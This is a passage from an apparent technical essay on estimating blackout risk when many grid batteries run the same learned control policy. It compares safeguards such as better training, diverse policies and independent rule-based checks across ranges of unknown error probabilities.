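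The model needs only a definition of a harmful action, so it can do without the idea of a defect. Zhang, for example, compares the policy's long-run reward and its violations of grid limits with those of a reference controller. A modeller could count an action as harmful if its result was worse than the reference controller's by more than a set margin. By that test, the Sammis–Star trip was harmful even though the relay followed its settings, but the separations that helped contain the blackout might not be.

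However, the objection reveals a weakness in the worked example. A network that always gives the same output for the same input does not err by chance, so q describes the modeller's ignorance of which states lead to wrong actions. Twenty copies in similar states will tend to act wrongly together, so a common share of 10% may be much too low. At 50%, the probability of losing the area is one in 200. At 100%, it is one in 100, more than 7,000 times the figure for independent errors. Local voltages differ between sites, so the true share is probably below 100%, but a modeller should include 100% in the range.

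### What survives not knowing the probability?

All of these probabilities are invented, and a result such as "one in 1,000" looks more precise than it is. Fitting q to the blackout record would not solve this, because OPA's p1 changed when researchers altered other parts of the model. Leaving the term out is no more cautious, because that sets the probability of a wrong action to zero. A modeller can instead repeat the calculation over the whole plausible range of every unknown and keep only the conclusions that hold throughout.

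The next table does this for three safeguards in the twenty-site example, with the common share held at 10%. It gives the probability of losing the area during one period of stress.

| Safeguard | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 26 |
| Better training that halves q | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 150 |
| Five different policies, each at four sites | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 15 |
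| A separate check at each site that stops 90% of wrong actions | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

The check beats better training in every column, and would for any value of q and any common share, so a planner can prefer it without knowing q. When a common cause makes all twenty sites act wrongly, there is a 4% chance that five or more wrong actions get past the checks, whereas halving q still leaves half of the common causes. Even a check that stopped 80% of wrong actions would let five or more through 37% of the time, which is also less than half.

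This ranking depends on the checks failing independently of each other and of the policy. If every site used the same check and it missed a tenth of common causes, the probability at q = 0.01 would be about one in 10,000, still better than halving q. But if the check were learned from the same data as the policy, it might miss the same cases the policy gets wrong. A fixed rule based on physical limits is less likely to have this problem. The factory used one that returned control to the old rules whenever a storage temperature left its permitted range. Stewart and colleagues similarly suggest that autonomous protection may need fallback and manual control.

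The ranking of five different policies changes with q. They are much better than improved training at the lowest value of q, slightly worse in the middle, and worse than no safeguard at all at the highest. Each policy has its own common cause, so common causes are five times as frequent, but each affects only four sites, one too few to black out the area. At q = 0.001, the other sixteen sites almost always behave correctly, so the area avoids a blackout. At q = 0.1, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them errs too, which is enough to cause one. The calculation assumes that the five policies have no errors in common, which is optimistic if their developers trained them in the same simulator.

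Some thresholds are useful even though q is unknown. In this example, five policies reduce the risk only if q is below about 0.015. A planner with good reason to think that q is far below this value does not need to know q exactly. Another threshold does not depend on q. The area can survive the loss of 900 MW, so if more than 900 MW of batteries run the same policy, a single common error can black it out. Grid operators could limit the capacity that runs any one policy, much as they already plan for the loss of their largest power station.

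A limit works better with some margin. If ten policies each ran at two sites, the probability of losing the area at q = 0.01 would be about one in 80,000, compared with one in 1,500 for five policies. At q = 0.1, ten policies would still be slightly worse than one, because independent errors are so common that four sites are often already out of action or close to it.

The absolute risk varies widely across the sweep. With no safeguard, it ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 26 in the table. If the common share can be anything from zero to 100%, the range widens to about one in 65 billion to one in ten. To turn this into an annual risk, the modeller would also need to know how often the grid leaves the training range, which might be once a decade or ten times a year. A regulator who asked whether the annual risk was below one in 1,000 could get either answer, depending on which values the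 modeller chose.
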